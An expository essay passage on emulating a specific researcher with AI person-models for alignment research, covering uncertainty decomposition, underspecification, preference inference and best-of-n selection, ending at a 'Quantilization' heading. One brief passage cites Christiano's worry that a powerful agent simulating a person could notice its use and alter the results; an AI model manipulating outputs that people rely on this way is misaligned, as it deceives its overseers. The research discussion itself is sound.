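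But the experiment reran only the audience, because the musicians had recorded their songs before it began. It therefore bears directly on whether Ruth's paper would become famous again, but only indirectly on whether she would write it again. Listeners were also expressing a taste, whereas a researcher who copies her colleagues' enthusiasm for a false theorem will eventually have trouble proving it. The results carry over best to her choice of topic, which depends on what other people find exciting. When she works alone for two weeks, she is more like the visitors who couldn't see the download counts, but if she spends six months with a colleague, his early enthusiasm for one approach could lead them both to pursue it.

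### A demonstration in Vienna

Biographies contain many stories of small events that changed the direction of someone's work. Merton quotes a letter from William Halsted, one of the founders of the Johns Hopkins medical school, about a visit to Vienna. A surgeon there named Wölfler had declared cocaine useless as a surgical anaesthetic, but Halsted showed him how to use it. Before Halsted left the city, Wölfler published an enthusiastic newspaper article about the drug without mentioning Halsted.

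An emulation of Wölfler trained on everything he wrote before that visit would have rejected cocaine, and rightly, since that was his view at the time. To predict the article, it would have needed information about the demonstration, which was as much an event in Halsted's life as in Wölfler's.

The only evidence for this is Halsted's own account, in a letter complaining that he didn't get credit. Wölfler may already have been changing his mind. Halsted also claims in the letter that he anticipated all of the surgeon Schleich's work by five or six years. If that is true, the technique would have arrived without Halsted, and the visit may have had little effect on surgery even if it greatly influenced what Wölfler wrote.

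The second case is John Fenn, who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 2002. Sinatra and colleagues mention that he published the prize-winning work late in his career, after Yale had forced him to retire. From this account we know only the order of events, not whether losing his post freed him to do his best work. He might have published the same work, or published it sooner, if Yale had let him stay.

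Stories like these can show that an outside event could change what somebody did, but not how likely the change was, because we don't see what would have happened without the event. They are also a biased sample, because people remember the demonstration that converted a surgeon and rarely write about the ones their hosts ignored.

### Testing an emulation on a known discovery

Giving an emulation the problem its original is famous for solving is a poor test if the original was lucky. Suppose Ruth worked on 40 problems over her career, had a 5% chance of solving each, and solved two. If a team runs her emulation once on each of those two, it will miss both discoveries about 90% of the time (0.95 × 0.95), even if it has exactly her abilities and habits. On all 40 problems it would solve two on average, but probably not the same two.

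In reality, her chances would vary from problem to problem, and she would tend to solve the ones that suited her. A faithful emulation should therefore do somewhat better than 5% on the problems she solved. How much better depends on how far her successes came from skill at those particular problems rather than chance, and we can't learn that from a list of her successes.

A success is also hard to interpret. Solving one of the problems in a single run is ten times more likely for an emulation that can solve such problems half the time than for one that shares Ruth's 5% chance. The more capable emulation would be more useful but a worse copy of her. An emulation may also have read about her discovery during training. To judge fidelity, it makes more sense to look at the attempts as well as the result. We could check whether the emulation tries the approaches she favoured, gives up where she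 would have, and fails about as often as she did.

For someone who just wants the problem solved, a low chance per run matters less, because software can try again. If each run independently has a chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* runs is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

| Independent runs | At least one success if *p* = 5% | At least one success if *p* = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% |
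| 14 | 51% | 13% |
| 45 | 90% | 36% |
| 230 | more than 99.9% | 90% |

If each run has a 5% chance of solving the problem, 14 runs give about an even chance of at least one solution, and 45 runs give a 90% chance. Ruth had only one run, so a team of 45 copies would very probably solve a problem that she would very probably have failed to solve. This doesn't make the copies unfaithful, since each run could still be just like one of hers.

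The table's figures hold only if the runs are independent. They won't be if every copy shares a mistaken belief about the problem, or if the copies can see one another's early results and all crowd onto one approach, as the visitors to Music Lab did. Somebody also has to recognise the successes, because only two or three of 45 runs would be expected to succeed and the rest might look nearly as convincing. A team can check a proof line by line, but if the runs produce arguments that some research direction is promising, the team may have 45 proposals in Ruth's style and no quick way to tell which ones are right.

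## Does the spread of answers reflect the person or the model's ignorance?

So far, Ruth's probabilities have come from a perfectly informed observer. A real team would have to get them from person-models, which may give different probabilities. Suppose two models of Ruth fit her record equally well, but one gives a 90% chance that she would take approach X to a new problem and the other gives 10%. The team has no reason to prefer either, so it averages them and gets 50%. It would also get 50% if each model gave 50%, representing Ruth as undecided.

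If Ruth has a strong preference that the team doesn't know, the spread of answers reflects the model's ignorance, which statisticians call epistemic uncertainty. Better information about her would remove it. If Ruth is undecided, the spread would remain even with a perfect model of her, because it reflects her own variability, or aleatoric uncertainty. A faithful emulation should vary as much as Ruth does, but any further spread that comes from ignorance about her is a defect.

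### Splitting the variance

Let *Y* be 1 if Ruth takes approach X and 0 if she doesn't, and let *θ* be her true probability of taking it under the stated conditions. The team doesn't know *θ*, but it has some idea of which values are likely. The law of total variance then gives:

Var(*Y*) = E[*θ*(1 − *θ*)] + Var(*θ*)

E is the average over the possible values of *θ*, weighted by how likely the team thinks each one is. A yes-or-no choice with probability *θ* has a variance of *θ*(1 − *θ*), which is 0.25 for an even split and zero when the choice is certain. So the first term is the person's own variability, averaged over the possible values of *θ*. The second term measures how far apart those values are, which is the model's ignorance.

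The formula follows from *Y* always being 0 or 1. This makes *Y*² equal to *Y*, so the variance of *Y* is E[*θ*] − E[*θ*]². Subtracting and adding E[*θ*²] gives (E[*θ*] − E[*θ*²]) + (E[*θ*²] − E[*θ*]²), and the two brackets are the formula's two terms.

| What the team believes about *θ* | Forecast | Person's variability | Model's ignorance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
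| It is 90% or 10%, equally likely | 50% | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| It is 100% or 0%, equally likely | 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With the two disagreeing models, ignorance accounts for 64% of the variance. But the total variance depends only on the forecast, so nobody can tell from the 50% forecast alone how much of the variance comes from ignorance and how much from the person.

### Runs that share the same uncertainty

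The split matters most when a team runs many copies. The earlier calculation that 45 runs give a 90% chance of at least one solution assumed that each run had a known 5% chance. Suppose instead that the chance per run is 10% if the problem suits Ruth's way of working and zero if it doesn't, and the team thinks the two cases are equally likely. One run still has a 5% chance of success, but the chance of at least one success in *n* runs is ½ × (1 − 0.9^*n*).

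| Runs | At least one success if the rate is 5% | At least one success if the rate is 10% or zero |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 14 | 51% | 39% |
| 45 | 90% | 50% |
| 230 | more than 99.9% | 50% |

More runs can't raise the chance above 50%, because if the rate is zero, every run fails. Ignorance accounts for only 0.0025 of the 0.0475 variance in a single run's result, or about 5%. The rest is variability, which averages out over many runs. The ignorance doesn't average out, because every run shares it.

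The two cases also call for different decisions after repeated failures. If 45 runs fail and the rate is known to be 5%, the next run still has a 5% chance. If the rate was either 10% or zero, the failures make it over 99% likely that it is zero, and the next run has less than a 0.1% chance. In that case, the team should probably stop.

The model's ignorance can also make a group of emulations behave unlike a group of true copies of Ruth. Suppose she takes approach X either 90% or 10% of the time, and the model gives these possibilities equal odds, so its averaged forecast is 50%. Ten true copies would split evenly between X and the alternative only about once in 700 tries, while ten emulations that each follow the forecast would do so about a quarter of the time. Following the forecast may still be a sensible way to cover both possibilities.

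### Why more samples don't help

Running the emulation many times shows how much its answers vary, but not whether the variation comes from Ruth or from the model's ignorance. An emulation that has merged the two views of Ruth into a single forecast will take approach X in about half the runs, and so will a perfect emulation of an undecided Ruth. In both cases, two separate runs agree half the time, since nothing carries over from one to the next. A thousand runs would only measure the 50% more precisely. If the team runs only the model that gives 90%, it will see a consistent preference and no sign of the rival model.

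*Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of asking a language model about digit 5641 of π. The model may give the same low probability to the reply "That is 7" either because it hasn't learned the digit or because there are many other good replies, such as "Sure, it's an odd number".

The amount of variation also depends on a setting called temperature, which controls how randomly a language model picks its words. At a temperature of zero it nearly always picks the likeliest word, so repeated runs hardly differ, even though changing the setting adds no information about Ruth.

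*Answering the persona, not the person* measured how much a model's answers vary between runs. GPT-5-mini received descriptions of 1,000 respondents to the European Social Survey, each containing 31 facts such as country, education and personal values. It answered 15 attitude questions three times for each person, in separate conversations. On average, 17.5% of the variance in its answers came from differences between runs, and the rest from stable differences between the people described.

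If the model's runs were like a sample of real people who fit the description, the variance between runs should be about as large as the variance among people that the 31 facts leave unexplained. It was only 12% as large, because the model gave much the same answer each time to questions on which the description left a great deal open. So the spread between runs doesn't measure the total uncertainty correctly, let alone its two parts.

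The percentage can also be misleading on its own. Differences between runs made up the largest share of the variance, 35.5%, on a question about interest in politics. Yet the model gave the same answer in all three runs for 88% of people there, because it described nearly everyone as "quite interested". The total variance was so small that a few changed answers made up a third of it.

Repeated answers can also be consistently wrong. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) gave 31 models the profiles of 30 Lithuanian employees and drew 20 answers per person from each model. For the statement "I don't like changes", rated from 1 to 5, a model's 20 answers for one person had an average standard deviation of 0.21 points, compared with 0.83 among the 30 employees. A model's average answer for a person had almost no relation to the person's real answer, with a mean correlation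 of 0.05.

One employee, a 29-year-old woman, answered 4, the strongest dislike of change in the group. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 2 for her all 20 times, and Gemini 3 Flash answered 2 nineteen times and 1 once. A team that took this spread as a measure of her own variability would conclude that she was consistently relaxed about change. Grok 4.3 came closer, with eleven 4s, four 3s and five 2s, so in her case the model with the most scattered answers was the most accurate.

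The models in both studies had only a short profile to go on, so a person-model with years of someone's writing might do better.

### Predicting two answers at once

Johnson and colleagues train a model on pairs of independent answers to the same question. The model predicts one answer, then is shown it and predicts the other. Seeing the first answer improves the second prediction only if the model didn't already have the right probabilities. The paper's title likens this to a student looking at a neighbour's answers, which an expert wouldn't need to do.

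Suppose Ruth could answer the same problem twice as if for the first time. If she is equally likely to take either approach, her answers agree 50% of the time. If her probability of taking approach X is 90%, her answers agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). They also agree 82% of the time if that probability is 10%. The team can therefore expect 82% agreement without knowing which of its two models is right.

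The same calculation gives the exact size of the ignorance. For any answer, we multiply its probability by how much that probability rises once the model has seen the same answer given before:

ignorance = P(X) × [P(X again, after seeing X) − P(X)]

For the two disagreeing models, this is 0.5 × (0.82 − 0.5), or 0.16, as in the table. For an undecided Ruth it is 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.5), or zero.

Johnson and colleagues prove that this works whenever the model's predictions of pairs are calibrated. Its estimated ignorance then equals the average squared gap between its probabilities and the true ones, over all the questions it can't distinguish. They tested the method on ambiguous images, artificial language tasks and a navigation task, and it estimated the gaps better than existing methods. They didn't test it on models of individual people.

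For a person-model, both answers would have to come from the same person. Answers from two different experts, which Johnson and colleagues suggest for labelling images, would show how much experts differ from each other rather than how much Ruth varies. The answers also have to be independent. If Ruth remembers her last answer and repeats it to be consistent, her answers will agree more often than her real probabilities imply, and the method will count the extra agreement as the model's ignorance. Surveys that repeat their questions after some weeks, like those used to measure occasion noise, come fairly close to meeting both requirements.

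Pairs of runs are less informative when the model's ignorance accounts for little of the variance. In the 45-run example, two runs have the same result 91% of the time if the rate is equally likely to be 10% or zero, and 90.5% of the time if it is 5%. It would take thousands of pairs to distinguish these two cases, even though they imply very different chances of solving the problem.

Ruth hasn't given a pair of answers to a problem she has never faced. A model trained on pairs of answers to other problems could still estimate its ignorance about the new one. But the proof, like the guarantees for calibration, covers only questions from the same source as the training questions.

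### Asking the person when the models disagree

Another method keeps a list of candidate models and asks the person whenever they disagree too much. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, describe an imitator that works as follows:

1. It starts with a list of candidate models of the person and gives each a weight, which is the probability that this candidate is the right one.
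2. Each time the person chooses an action, it raises the weights of the candidates that predicted the choice well and lowers the others. It doesn't update on actions it chose itself.
3. It ranks the candidates by weight. It keeps each one whose weight is at least a small fraction *α* of the combined weight of that candidate and all those ranked above it.
4. For each possible action, it takes the lowest probability that any remaining candidate gives.
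5. It acts with those probabilities. They usually add up to less than 100%, and with the remaining probability it asks the person to choose.

Across the two models of Ruth, the lowest probability is 10% for approach X and 10% for the alternative, so the imitator acts by itself 20% of the time and asks Ruth 80% of the time. If both models give each approach 50%, the lowest probabilities add up to 100% and it never asks. The imitator therefore asks because of its own ignorance about Ruth, not because her choices vary.

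Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. For each request she makes four yes-or-no choices, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. She chooses by intuition, with probabilities she couldn't write down. The clients want variety in particular proportions and leave if the recommendations clearly stop matching them, so always making her most likely choice would drive them away. The imitator started with about half a million candidate models of the agent. Over 32,768 time steps, of which about 12,300 would have brought a request, it queried her an average of about 487 times. No client left in any of the 20 trials.

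The guarantees assume that a candidate on the list matches the person exactly. That candidate, with starting weight *w*, has a probability of at least 1 − *α*/*w* of staying among those the imitator keeps. If it does, the imitator's choices approach the person's. Requests for help also become rarer over time, and anything extremely unlikely with the person in charge remains unlikely with the imitator in charge.

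Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is unrealistic in many settings, because a computational model of a person will always differ somewhat from the person. They also acknowledge that choosing *α* well requires estimating *w*, and that they have no general guidance on how to do so. The proven limit on how often the imitator asks is also very loose. It grows with the cube of 1/*α*, and *α* was 10^−14 in the travel example, so the proof alone would allow far more than 487 requests.

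The method also needs a person who can answer. If the candidates disagree about how to approach a whole problem, Ruth has to work on it herself. A long period without requests also doesn't mean the imitator has finished learning. Cohen and colleagues mention an extreme case in which many candidates match the person almost everywhere, but each goes wrong at a different step. The record up to a given step can't rule out a candidate that first goes wrong there, and for models fitted to the same writings, a problem the person never faced could easily be such a step.

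Without Ruth, a team can still use the 80% as a warning. It could decline to use the emulation on that problem, or show readers both predictions.

### Does the split depend on the list of models?

Disagreement among a team's candidate models can fail to reveal the team's ignorance, because the models may all leave out the same fact. Suppose Ruth always tries a proof when data are scarce and never when they are plentiful, and data are scarce in half of her problems. If every candidate model ignores the availability of data, they will all give a 50% chance that she tries a proof. Ruth is never undecided, so the whole variance of 0.25 comes from the team's ignorance.

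Johnson and colleagues produced this failure in an artificial example where the true probabilities changed quickly in some places and slowly in others. With plenty of data, a group of separately trained models and a standard statistical method both became confident where they were wrong, because neither could represent the true pattern. Real language models may have a similar problem. In Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė's example, nearly all 31 models predicted that employees who considered the changes irrelevant to them would dislike change. That link was weak among real employees, so the models' agreement was poor evidence that they were right.

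One response, which Cohen and colleagues consider, is to list every program that runs within a certain time, with more weight on shorter programs. This leaves out very little, but a program's length depends on the programming language, and they know of no clear way to choose one. A longer list also gives the right candidate less weight. If *α* is set in proportion to that weight, halving the weight multiplies the limit on requests for help by about 16.

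Two answers to the same problem are a better solution where we can get them. The Ruth of this example would make the same choice both times, while an undecided Ruth would do so only half the time. The team could therefore detect its ignorance from the pairs even if nobody had thought of data as the explanation. Johnson and colleagues show that for yes-or-no questions, a set of paired answers gives valid limits on the true probabilities, even if the model is poorly calibrated and without any assumption about the true pattern. This is impossible in general with only one answer per question.

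A more philosophical version of the objection is that any variability in a person's answers would disappear with enough detail, so it only reflects ignorance. Perhaps Ruth would choose a proof on some mornings and an experiment on others, depending on what she had just read. A model that included what she had read could predict her choice perfectly, so it seems that she was never undecided and the team merely lacked information.

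Whether the spread reflects Ruth or the model's ignorance depends on what the question specifies. If it specifies what she read that morning, her choice is settled and the remaining uncertainty is the model's ignorance. If it leaves her reading open, her choice varies, and a faithful emulation should vary too. Once the question is fixed, comparing more models doesn't change how much Ruth varies. The pairs of answers used to measure her variation also have to fit the question. Two answers from the same morning would make her look decided, while two from different months would include the effect of her reading.

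This settles what the split means, but a team has no pairs for a problem the person never faced, and may have nobody to ask. It can still report that Ruth's chance of taking approach X is 10% under one model and 90% under the other, which is more informative than reporting the average of 50%. If all its models give 50%, the team can't tell whether Ruth is undecided or the models all fail to capture the same thing about her.

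## Why do models fitted to the same writings disagree on new problems?

Many rules fit any finite record, and they can disagree about cases outside it. Philosophers call this underdetermination. Suppose that in her papers Ruth rejects 14 results by other people and accepts 9. The 14 she rejects all rest on an unproved assumption, and they all come from one school, a group of former physicists who study AI systems as if they were gases.

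| | By the physicists | By anyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Rests on an unproved assumption | She rejects all 14 | No examples |
| Proves everything it uses | No examples | She accepts all 9 |

One model of Ruth has learned that she distrusts unproved assumptions, and another has learned that she distrusts the physicists. Both agree with Ruth on everything she published. The team then asks them how to tell whether an AI system's stated reasons are its real reasons. The most promising approach depends on an unproved assumption from linguistics. The first model rejects the approach and tries to prove the assumption, while the second accepts the assumption and builds on it.

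Each of the two empty cells could be "accepts" or "rejects", so four rules fit Ruth's record. Real papers differ in many more than two ways. Ten yes-or-no features give 2^10, or 1,024, kinds of paper. If Ruth had judged 200 papers, each of a different kind, 824 kinds would remain, and 2^824 rules would fit her judgments. For any kind she never judged, exactly half of those rules predict that she would accept it. So her record gives us no reason to prefer either prediction unless we assume that some rules are more likely than others.

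The philosopher Saul Kripke imagined someone who has never added a number as large as 57. All her sums fit addition, but they also fit "quus", a rule that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Kripke asked what could make it true that she meant addition all along. Someone who only wants to predict her answer to 68 + 57 has a similar problem, because her past sums are consistent with both 125 and 5.

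We expect 125 because addition is simpler than quus, and a preference for simple rules does rule out quus. That preference itself needs some defence. *A Priori*, an essay on Occam's razor (the advice to prefer simpler explanations), points out that "Occam's razor works until October 8th, 2007 and then stops" fitted all the evidence available up to that date. A more practical problem is that Ruth's two rules are about equally simple, and the wrong one may even be easier to learn. A model can recognise the physicists by their names, jargon and citations, but it has to follow an argument to notice that a step is unproved.

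### Equal scores and different behaviour

The same problem occurs in machine learning. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that score equally well on held-out data. These models may behave very differently on other kinds of data.

Researchers trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in the random numbers used in training. On ordinary test images, all 50 were right about 75.9% of the time, within about a tenth of a point. The researchers then tested them on ObjectNet, a collection of photographs showing familiar objects in unusual settings. Two classifiers disagreed on 51% of those images, compared with 25% of ordinary images of the same kinds of object. Average accuracy on ObjectNet was only 26%, so many of these disagreements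 were between two wrong answers. The classifiers' scores on ObjectNet were also nearly equal, so anyone who looked only at scores would have missed the disagreement there too. A larger model with more training disagreed less, on 9% of ordinary images and 25% of the unusual ones.

Another of their experiments is closer to fine-tuning a model on Ruth's papers. They trained five copies of a language model, then fine-tuned each copy 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are in meaning. Each resulting model's judgments had a correlation of between 0.87 and 0.90 with people's. They then tested how strongly each model associated professions with men or women. The correlation between these associations and the real share of women in each profession ranged from about 0.3 to 0.7. Some models had relied on gender much more than others, but this difference didn't show in their test scores.

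D'Amour and colleagues also give an example that doesn't involve neural networks. In a simple model of an epidemic, an infected person infects *β* others per day at first and stays infectious for *D* days. Early on, cases grow at a daily rate of

*β* − 1/*D*

so early case counts can reveal this difference but not *β* and *D* separately. If *β* is 0.7 and *D* is 2 days, the rate is 0.2. It is also 0.2 if *β* is 0.25 and *D* is 20 days. The two versions fit the early counts equally well, but in the first about 5% of the population is infectious at the peak, and in the second about 48%. More precise early counts wouldn't help. What would help is a different sort of data, such as a study of how long patients stay infectious. More papers of the kind Ruth already wrote may be as little use for choosing between the two models of her.

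Researchers have trained models on large collections of human decisions. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports that one of these models, Centaur, predicts the behavior of people it was not trained on and carries over to new tasks. That is encouraging for predicting people in general, but the same paper describes a later benchmark on which giving an ordinary chat model a persona did not improve its predictions of individuals.

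*Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) compared six language models given the same personal data from Twin-2K-500, the survey that Ahn and colleagues used. The models' accuracy was similar, between 67.8% and 72.0%, but they differed in how many of the human participants' 16 experimental effects they reproduced. One such effect was a reluctance to abandon something already paid for. The most accurate model reproduced 7 effects, the fourth most accurate reproduced 11, and another reproduced only 5. These effects concern groups, so they don't tell us how often two models would disagree about the same person. But the results show that a team choosing between models of nearly equal accuracy could get quite different behaviour depending on its choice.

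When the models agreed, they were often all wrong. In one scenario, about 45% of people typically refuse a vaccine because they would rather do nothing than risk causing harm, but five of the models had refusal rates between 0.2% and 9.4%.

Models can also reach a low average error without using the person's record. Di Cursi and colleagues ran their personality questionnaire with and without each person's Facebook posts. On openness to experience, scored from 1 to 5, the model Gemma had an average error of 0.49 with the posts and 0.47 without them. GPT-4 improved a little with the posts, from 0.58 to 0.50, but its error was about 0.2 for the most open quarter of people and about 1.1 for the least open quarter. Since the group's median score was 4.25, a model could do well by treating almost everyone as open.

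Longer extracts from the posts didn't reliably reduce the error. The models were old or small, and the median person had written fewer than 900 words, so a current model with ten years of Ruth's papers might do much better. But in *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors*, models given a person's full survey data weren't significantly more accurate than models given only demographics.

### Goals and mistakes

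Perhaps the team could avoid these problems by working out what Ruth wants and how she reasons, then applying both to the new problem. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone can't separate the two. They describe a person by a reward function *R*, which scores actions by how well they serve her goals, and a planner *p*, which turns goals into behaviour and includes all her biases. Her policy *π*, or what she does in every situation, is then

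*p*(*R*) = *π*

For any goals whatever, some planner turns them into exactly her behaviour. Each of these accounts of Ruth fits everything she does:

| Her goals | How she reasons | Length of the shortest description |
|---|---|---|
| To find the truth | Fairly well, with some biases | Probably long |
| To avoid finding the truth | Exactly backwards from the row above | About the same as the row above |
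| None | She ignores goals and does what Ruth does | Close to the minimum |
| To do exactly what Ruth does | Perfectly | Close to the minimum |
| To do anything except what Ruth does | She always picks the worst option by her own standards | Close to the minimum |

Choosing the simplest account of Ruth's behaviour doesn't settle even whether she wants the truth or its opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program, and they show that in any reasonable programming language the second row is about as simple as the first. Any account that reproduces her behaviour has to contain the information needed to generate it. The last three rows add almost nothing to that, but the sensible account in the first row also has to specify which of her actions are mistakes and how large each mistake is. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that this takes a lot of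 extra information, because people from different cultures judge rationality differently, and one person's judgment can change with the order of the questions.

This result is less of a problem for copying than it may seem. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the person's whole policy, and so can predict everything she does. All five rows make the same predictions, so someone who only wants a copy doesn't need to choose between them. "She does what Ruth does" is enough to specify an emulation, even though it is useless as a theory of her goals. The choice matters if the team wants to correct her mistakes, because the first two rows would then lead to opposite recommendations.

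A real team knows only part of Ruth's policy, so different guesses about her goals can lead to different predictions. Suppose she rarely runs experiments. She may want the quickest answer and overestimate how long experiments take, or she may estimate the time correctly and dislike the work. If a colleague shows her that an experiment would take only two days, she would probably run it in the first case and not in the second. The team could learn from her reaction which prediction to trust. If she still refuses, someone could insist that she wants the quickest answer and is irrationally ignoring her colleague, but for a team trying to copy her, this is only another description of the same refusal. The team can find out what Ruth will do by observing her more, even though observation can never establish which of her actions are mistakes.

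### The shortest program may not be a model of Ruth

Favouring the simplest model can also go wrong when the goal is only to predict. In *Hazards for formal specifications*, Christiano (2011) considered defining a person mathematically as the shortest program that reproduces their behaviour. If the universe is deterministic and has a short description, the shortest such program may consist mainly of that description. It would simulate the universe and locate Ruth's papers within it.

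Such a program would reproduce every paper but still be hard to use as an emulation, because Ruth never works on the new problem in the universe it simulates. To get her answer, someone would have to change that universe so that she does, which again raises the earlier questions of when she gets the problem and what else is different. Christiano also considered a case in which a more powerful agent simulates the person. That agent might notice that others are using the simulation to learn about the person, and alter the results.

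Other people also shaped the papers published under Ruth's name. Referees demanded extra caution, co-authors wrote whole sections, and editors cut the speculative parts. A language model fine-tuned on these papers may predict them very well because it has learned what gets published under her name, including other people's habits. Two models could reproduce her papers equally well and still disagree about how cautious she would be in a private research note.

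### What published papers leave out

Published papers also leave out most of what didn't work. Suppose Ruth started on 40 problems, trying a proof first on 20 and an experiment first on the other 20. Ten of the proofs led to papers, but only two of the experiments did. A model could learn from these 12 papers that she tries a proof first 83% of the time. Another could learn that she tries each equally often, but that her proofs lead to papers more often. Both fit the published record, but only the second correctly describes how she starts work.

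A list of Ruth's abandoned attempts would settle the disagreement. Such attempts matter a lot for an emulation, because it has to decide what to try before anybody knows what will work. Her reasons for dropping a problem matter too, though they wouldn't normally appear in a paper. If she left a problem because she found a flaw in the whole approach, she would probably avoid similar problems. If she left it because a grant ran out, she might be glad to return to something like it.

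Drafts can show what she considered and removed. Dated drafts also show how her opinion changed, which a single final version can't. Similarly, *Synthetic Personalities* notes that surveys that question the same people for years record changes within a person. It also notes that no set of inputs captures a person completely, but the team only needs data that separate the models it is choosing between.

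### Data that would narrow the candidates

The easiest method is to ask Ruth about cases on which the models disagree. The team could show her a result that rests on an unproved assumption but doesn't come from the physicists. This would take ten minutes and distinguish the two models better than another hundred papers of the kinds she has already judged. To find such cases, the team can train several models with different random seeds, as D'Amour and colleagues did, and look for inputs on which they disagree.

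A well-chosen question can rule out half the remaining candidate rules. Suppose the team knows that Ruth's judgments depend on just one of the ten features, but not which one or in which direction. That leaves 20 possible rules, and five questions are enough to find the right one if she answers consistently. Without that assumption, the team learns about only one kind of paper from each answer, and she would have to judge all 824 remaining kinds.

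Ruth's inconsistency makes it slower to tell the models apart. If one model gives a 90% chance that she accepts a result and the other gives 10%, each independent answer changes the odds between the models by a factor of 9, and two matching answers change them by a factor of 81. If the models give 60% and 40%, each answer changes the odds by a factor of only 1.5, so one kind of answer would have to outnumber the other by 11 to have a similar effect. Cohen and colleagues' imitator, which asks the person when its candidates disagree, gives some support for this method, but they tested it only on a simulated travel agent.

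The best evidence from real people is for interviews. Park and colleagues' models predicted survey answers much better with an interview than with demographics alone, though they still did poorly on the economic games. What the interviewer asks about also matters. When Zhang and Ma predicted people's answers to a personality questionnaire, using only the information most closely related to the traits worked nearly as well as using all of it. The models' answers also became more alike in structure as the information became richer. An interviewer should therefore probably spend most of the two hours on the problems Ruth abandoned and little on her childhood.

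An interview records the reasons Ruth gives afterwards, which may not be how she decided. The team could instead record her thinking aloud while she works. If she read the linguists' assumption and said "nobody has proved this" before looking at who wrote it, that would be good evidence for one of the two models. The recording would also include approaches she considered for a minute and dropped. But talking may change how she works, and she can't report steps she doesn't notice. The evidence for this method is also weaker than for interviews. The students who rated hypothetical utility plants described their decisions in ways that led to somewhat stable predictions, but stable descriptions can still be wrong, and rating a plant is much easier than doing research.

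Wyeth suggested going further in *Alignment as uploading with more steps* (2025), a proposal for building an emulation gradually through imitation. The system would predict what a person does next from her situation and from recordings of her brain activity and other bodily signals. With very recent recordings, it could simply detect a decision she had already made, so Wyeth would supply older and older recordings as training went on, making the system predict more of her thinking for itself. The hope is that simulating the person is the easiest way to do this, and that the simulation also works on new tasks.

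Brain recordings could in principle distinguish two Ruths who write the same sentence for different reasons, but Wyeth's proposal reports no experiment. Wyeth says the biggest obstacle is that the recordings and other inputs must include everything from the outside world that affects the person's actions, or the system will have to model the world as well as the person. A commenter added that a person's brain state keeps changing and that sensors would probably miss much of it, so it is unclear how much extra data would make up for the gap.

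Wyeth also advised building the system from scratch rather than starting from a large language model. When a member of the sideloading project described in the comments how well long prompts worked, Wyeth replied that fine-tuning a large language model is unlikely to give an emulation that generalizes properly, and that prompting is worse. But a system built from scratch would have to learn everything Ruth knows about mathematics from recordings of her, and those would cover only the problems she worked on while she wore the sensors.

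## Which version of the person should be emulated?

Suppose an alignment team has settled the conditions for emulating Ruth. In 2021, with two weeks and nobody to talk to, she works on how to tell whether an AI system's stated reasons are its real ones. The team still has to decide which version of Ruth to emulate. On a typical day, she would probably sketch a theorem about a very small system, perhaps with a gap in the argument. On her best day, she would choose a more revealing system and notice the gap. After a century of reflection, she might decide that "real reasons" has three different meanings and that her theorem doesn't address any of them.

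### A typical day

Ruth's typical day depends on which days we count. Suppose she works 200 days a year, and is rested on 150 of them and tired on 50. One in ten of the research proposals she writes when rested contains a serious mistake, compared with four in ten when she is tired. If she writes one proposal every working day, 17.5% of them contain a serious mistake. If she writes three times as many per day when rested as when tired, the figure is 13%. If "typical" means her most common kind of day, it is 10%.

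A faithful emulation of Ruth has to be as tired and careless as she is, unless the team leaves out her tired days. If 17.5% of proposals have serious mistakes, a batch of 45 would include about eight of them. An emulation needs those mistakes to predict Ruth, but people who want to use her work would rather do without them.

One remedy is to emulate Ruth only under good conditions. A team with a brain emulation could start every run from a state saved on a morning when she was rested, which would bring the rate of mistakes down to 10% without anyone having to judge the proposals. A language model doesn't get tired, but it learns from what she wrote on both tired and rested days, and from papers whose mistakes referees had already caught, so its rate of mistakes may not match hers on either kind of day.

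Removing fatigue could also change Ruth's decisions. If she gives up on hopeless problems partly because she gets tired of them, an emulation that never tires might work on one for years.

### The best of *n* attempts

Ruth's "best day" can also mean the day she does her best work, whatever the conditions. A team can imitate this with best-of-*n* sampling, which means running the emulation *n* times and keeping the best result. If the quality of her proposals follows a bell curve, the best of 16 will on average be about 1.77 standard deviations above her mean.

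| Attempts | Expected quality of the best, in standard deviations above her mean | Time Ruth would need at 200 attempts a year | Share of her attempts that are at least this good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | A week | 1 in 7 |
| 16 | 1.77 | A month | 1 in 26 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 5 years | 1 in 1,700 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 5,000 years | 1 in 1.7 million |

The best of 16 proposals is the best Ruth would write in about a month, which is a reasonable way to define a good day. The best of a million is one she would almost certainly never write. It also depends on the part of the emulation we know least about. Her record contains few examples of her very best work and none of work this unusual, so the emulation has to extrapolate.

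Someone also has to judge which attempt is best, so the result reflects the judge as well as Ruth. Suppose the judge's scores correlate 0.5 with real quality and otherwise depend only on how confident a proposal sounds, which is unrelated to its quality. On average, the best-scoring of 16 attempts will be 0.88 standard deviations better than Ruth's usual work, but 1.53 standard deviations more confident. With 1,000 attempts, it will be 1.62 better and 2.81 more confident, so a team choosing from enough attempts would get proposals in a tone Ruth hardly ever uses.

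Ruth could be the judge herself. This would stay closer to how she works, since she already writes several drafts and throws most of them away. But she would have to read all 16 proposals, or the team would need an emulation of her judgment too.

### Quantilization

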